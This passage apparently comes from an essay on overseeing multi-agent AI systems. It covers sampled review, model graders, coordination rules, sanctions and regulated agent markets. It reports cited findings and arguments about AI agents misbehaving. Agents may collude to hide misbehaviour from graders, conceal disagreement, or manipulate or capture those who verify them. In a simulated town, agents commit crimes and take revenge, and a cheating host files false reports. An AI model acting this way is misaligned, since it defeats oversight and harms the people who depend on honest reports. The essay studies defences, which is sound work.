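Reviewers may also be unable to judge what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request for approval gave the user too little information, such as a command to run a script but not what the script did. These are all reports of failures, so they don't show how often approval works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people who mostly approve automated work may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it.

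### What a 1% sample catches

Reviewing a random sample keeps the workload manageable. If a person reviews a share $s$ of all decisions and the same mistake occurs $m$ times, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With $s = 0.01$, a mistake that occurs once has a 1% chance of coming up for review. One that occurs 300 times has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of coming up at least once. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reviewer recognises the mistake only half the time.

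| Times the mistake occurs | Chance that the reviewer sees it | Chance that the reviewer sees and recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Sampling is a good way for people to check agents' work because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make a vote among the copies less reliable, but a reviewer who finds one case can then correct the rest. If 300 clerks each made a different mistake, the reviewer would be just as likely to see at least one, but correcting it would leave the other 299.

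The calculation assumes that every decision is equally likely to be selected and that agents can't tell which ones a person will read. The last column also assumes that each case gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the mistake, but a reviewer who shares the agents' misunderstanding will miss it all 300 times.

Above all, sampling finds mistakes after they have happened. If reviewers check 1% of decisions, an average of 99 faulty ones take effect before a reviewer sees one. That may be acceptable for letters that give the wrong opening hours, because the council can send corrections. But even one payment to a fraudster, or one deletion of the only copy of a record, would be unacceptable.

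Review in advance is worth its cost $r$ when

$$p\,d\,L > r$$

where $p$ is the chance that the decision is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer notices, and $L$ the loss if it goes through. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes and each review costs £4. Reviewing a deletion that could cost £50,000 saves £40 on average. Reviewing a letter that could cost £5 saves less than a penny. Decisions therefore need review before they take effect when a single mistake would be very costly or impossible to undo, even if mistakes are rare.

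Reviewing even a 1% sample can also take many hours. If agents make 30,000 decisions a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing 1% of them takes 25 hours a day, which requires more than three full-time reviewers. Reviewing every decision would require more than 300.

### Five places for review

A person can review the task before the agents start, step in at certain points while they work, or examine what they have produced.

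| Place | What a person can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | agents doing the wrong job well | agents lose or change a condition later |
| Irreversible actions | a single disastrous step | many small steps add up to harm |
| Disputes between agents | agents deciding something that isn't theirs to decide | all the agents agree on a mistake |
| Random samples | a common mistake continuing for long | a rare mistake goes unseen |
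| The final result | people relying on bad work | agents have already caused harm along the way |

Specifications are usually short, so reviewing them takes little time. In the Fermat project, nobody could have read 13 million lines of proof, but a person could check the one-line statement of the theorem. A specification can also settle priorities before they cause trouble, as a ranked list did for the agents preparing a software release. But a correct specification doesn't prevent the kind of loss that put the bus timetable online without approval. A person or a program has to compare the agents' actions with the original text.

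It is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues want humans to verify agents' code, payments and messages before these affect the outside world. Taken literally, this covers most of what a useful agent does, and reviewers would soon approve requests out of habit. A shorter list, such as deletions, large payments and changes to permissions, would be easier to enforce. It would need limits on totals as well as on single actions, or ten agents could still spend £500 each on the same unapproved project.

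Disputes between agents help people find the cases where human authority matters. In many of the truces Anthropic observed between agents with conflicting instructions, the agents asked for a person to decide. But agents that share a mistake won't disagree about it, and agents that notice a mistake may hide their disagreement.

A procedure that can decline to answer has the same weakness. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested one such procedure, a "Tribunal", on 300 real claims. Two agents propose quotations that support or contradict a claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side it was meant to help. Fixed rules turn these judgements into a verdict or an abstention.

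The Tribunal abstained on almost half of the claims, so a person would have about 150 to read. But only 77% to 81% of its verdicts were correct. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the Tribunal and the single models they tested still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. A person who saw only the abstentions would have missed these mistakes.

Reviewing the final result works best when the reviewer can check it without redoing the work. An explanation written by the agents may not help. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers did worse with a convincing but wrong explanation than with none, while showing them passages from the sources was safer. An official reviewing the bus report would therefore do better with the original table than with the agents' account of how they read it.

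### Can another model replace the reviewer?

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that adding another model as a grader won't be enough, even though a model is cheaper than a person and can work without breaks. If misbehaviour earns high rewards in training, a grader that punishes it creates an incentive for models to misbehave more subtly, or even to work together to hide it from the grader. Anderson recommends monitors that differ from the agents they watch, ideally from other model families.

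Pavlíček and colleagues' results support one objection to this advice, that a model from another family may make the same mistakes. Giving the Tribunal a larger auditor, or one from another family, made its verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the verdicts from the single model used for comparison. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it gave one, and the single model's otherwise, raised the single model's score from 186 correct claims to 195. Asking the single model five times and taking a vote reached 196 at a similar cost. The experiment doesn't test Anderson's point about concealment, because nobody was trying to deceive the auditor.

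Teams that mix models from different makers have produced both large gains and large losses. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed teams of eight agents beat the best single-model team by up to 14 percentage points on logic questions. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams mixing two small models did worse than teams made up only of the better model in six of eight cases. On hard arithmetic, one mixed team scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for copies of its better model.

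Mixing model families makes errors less alike, but usually not by much. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that mixing three families lowered the correlation between agents from 0.89 to 0.74 on a set of hard knowledge questions. By the formula for effective votes, 30 agents were equivalent to 1.3 independent ones instead of 1.1. On hard arithmetic, the equivalent number rose from 1.8 to 2.2. Adding a much weaker model can easily lower accuracy by more than mixing raises it.

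A mixed team can also fail to benefit from its variety. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that teams with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic caught cases that single-company teams missed. On one set of cases, though, they did no better than a team of OpenAI models, because the other two models outvoted the OpenAI model's correct diagnoses as often as they corrected its wrong ones. Mixed teams may also coordinate less well. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams coordinated worse than the same models did in single-model teams, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although they typically did better on the basic tasks.

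*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared blind spots in three kinds of work: writing code, screening job applicants and reviewing scientific papers. Teams wrote code with fewer security flaws overall, but certain kinds of flaw became more common. In the hiring test, the researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. The other agents picked up its bias and kept it after the researchers removed that agent. Mixing model families didn't noticeably reduce these problems.

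Operators can get more from mixing models by measuring how the models differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* describes a way to do this without marked answers. The researchers gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well one model's replies helped a program compress another's. Replies that compress well together have more structure in common. Groups chosen with this test gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability. The test is small enough for an operator to try before choosing a second model as reviewer, but the study tested votes on exam-like questions, not agents reviewing each other's work.

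### Writing down the rules of coordination

People can also review the rules by which agents work together. In May 2026, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposed keeping these rules separate from the agents. A specification would state which agents take part, who may message whom, who decides what, when agents act, how the harness combines their outputs, when they stop, and what happens if one fails. An operator could then see, for example, that no agent is allowed to challenge a premature agreement, and could change that rule without changing the agents.

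To test the idea, the researchers put five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All the agents had the same tools and the same basic prompt, and none could search the web. The table gives each arrangement's Brier score, which is the average of

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

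| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three stages | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Separate forecasts, then combined | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Lead with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | not applicable |

Having agents discuss each question until they agreed worked worst, but with only 100 questions, none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For one actress who did receive a nomination, the agents that had to agree put the chance at 35%, while the other four arrangements produced estimates of 83% to 87%.

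The researchers had also predicted each arrangement's strengths and weaknesses. They say three of their five predictions held up, one only partly. They had expected a lead to produce well-calibrated forecasts, where events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but only discussion until agreement produced worse-calibrated ones.

The main doubt about the proposal is whether the rules can be separated from the agents. If they can, an arrangement should have similar strengths and weaknesses whichever model is used, and an experiment with one model can't show this. Rules about who speaks to whom also don't control the content of the messages. A pipeline could have followed its specification perfectly and still lost the bus timetable's missing condition.

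### Courts and reputations for agents

Human societies don't rely on a supervisor checking every decision. Anthropic points out that markets, courts and peer review work by changing what people gain from being honest or careless, not by making anyone a better judge of truth. Its red team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in models, wants similar institutions for agents, which currently have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

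One objection to penalties is that agents may not respond to them as people do. An operator can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at any time, so a bad reputation may have little effect on it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties in a simulated town whose residents all ran on xAI's model Grok. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. The researchers rebuilt the town from an earlier simulation, in which all ten Grok agents died within four days.

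In one study, punishment didn't change the offenders. Half of the sanctioned agents' next crimes came within an hour of game time, and offenders took revenge on those who had reported them. Better evidence may have discouraged others. A signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone, and four of five paired runs had fewer crimes with the record. But a single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this is weak evidence about how other agents would respond.

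Prevention worked much better. Software that checked each action against fixed rules before the action took effect blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. Such software should do this, so the result is more evidence of the software's reliability than of how the agents behave.

Agents may also punish badly when they do it themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game in which Gemini agents punished each other so often that they lost resources, while Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher. In another experiment, agents were told to be bold and vengeful. By the end of two of the ten runs, nearly all the agents were cheating, and agents were punishing those who had punished cheats.

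### Who controls the shared environment?

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) want safety researchers to invest as seriously in the environment agents share as in the agents themselves. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train agents to act like the ninety captains who turned back, but they think the effects of that training won't last if the environment rewards agents for acting like the other ten.

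How well an environment's rules work depends on who enforces them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this too, by dividing the town's agents among three organisations and letting one of them run the software that enforced the rules. There were no crimes while this host was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept filing complaints, and no agent proposed expelling the cheats, though the rules allowed it.

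When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. This supports having several independent enforcers, but the researchers designed the system they tested, and the agents had no way to attack it. Its rules also cover only what software can check, such as which tool an agent used and how often. They can't be used to determine whether a message is misleading, so people would still have to judge that.

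### A regulated market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a plan for markets, partly closed off from the rest of the economy, where agents trade with each other. They think very general abilities may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. Their plan has four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation.

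Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a reputation that affects what work it can get. Before taking on risky work, it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Small taxes on messages could discourage floods like the one that produced 2.4 million requests for a place in a queue. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous.

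Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on the layers failing for mostly unrelated reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all four miss only one in 10,000. If a shared cause decides the outcome for all four layers 30% of the time, as in the simple model of voting, all four miss about 3%, or 300 times as many. An AI overseer, an AI monitor and the agents they watch could easily share such a cause.

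The paper acknowledges other weak points in the plan. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the bodies that enforce the rules. A capable group of agents might also overwhelm or manipulate the people who verify its actions. The paper does not test the market as a whole, and it says many parts still need development.

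Circuit breakers could help with the volume problem if they slowed agents down when human reviewers fell behind. The triggers in the plan include sudden rises in trading and one group of agents seizing most of the resources. Another could be the number of decisions waiting for a person.
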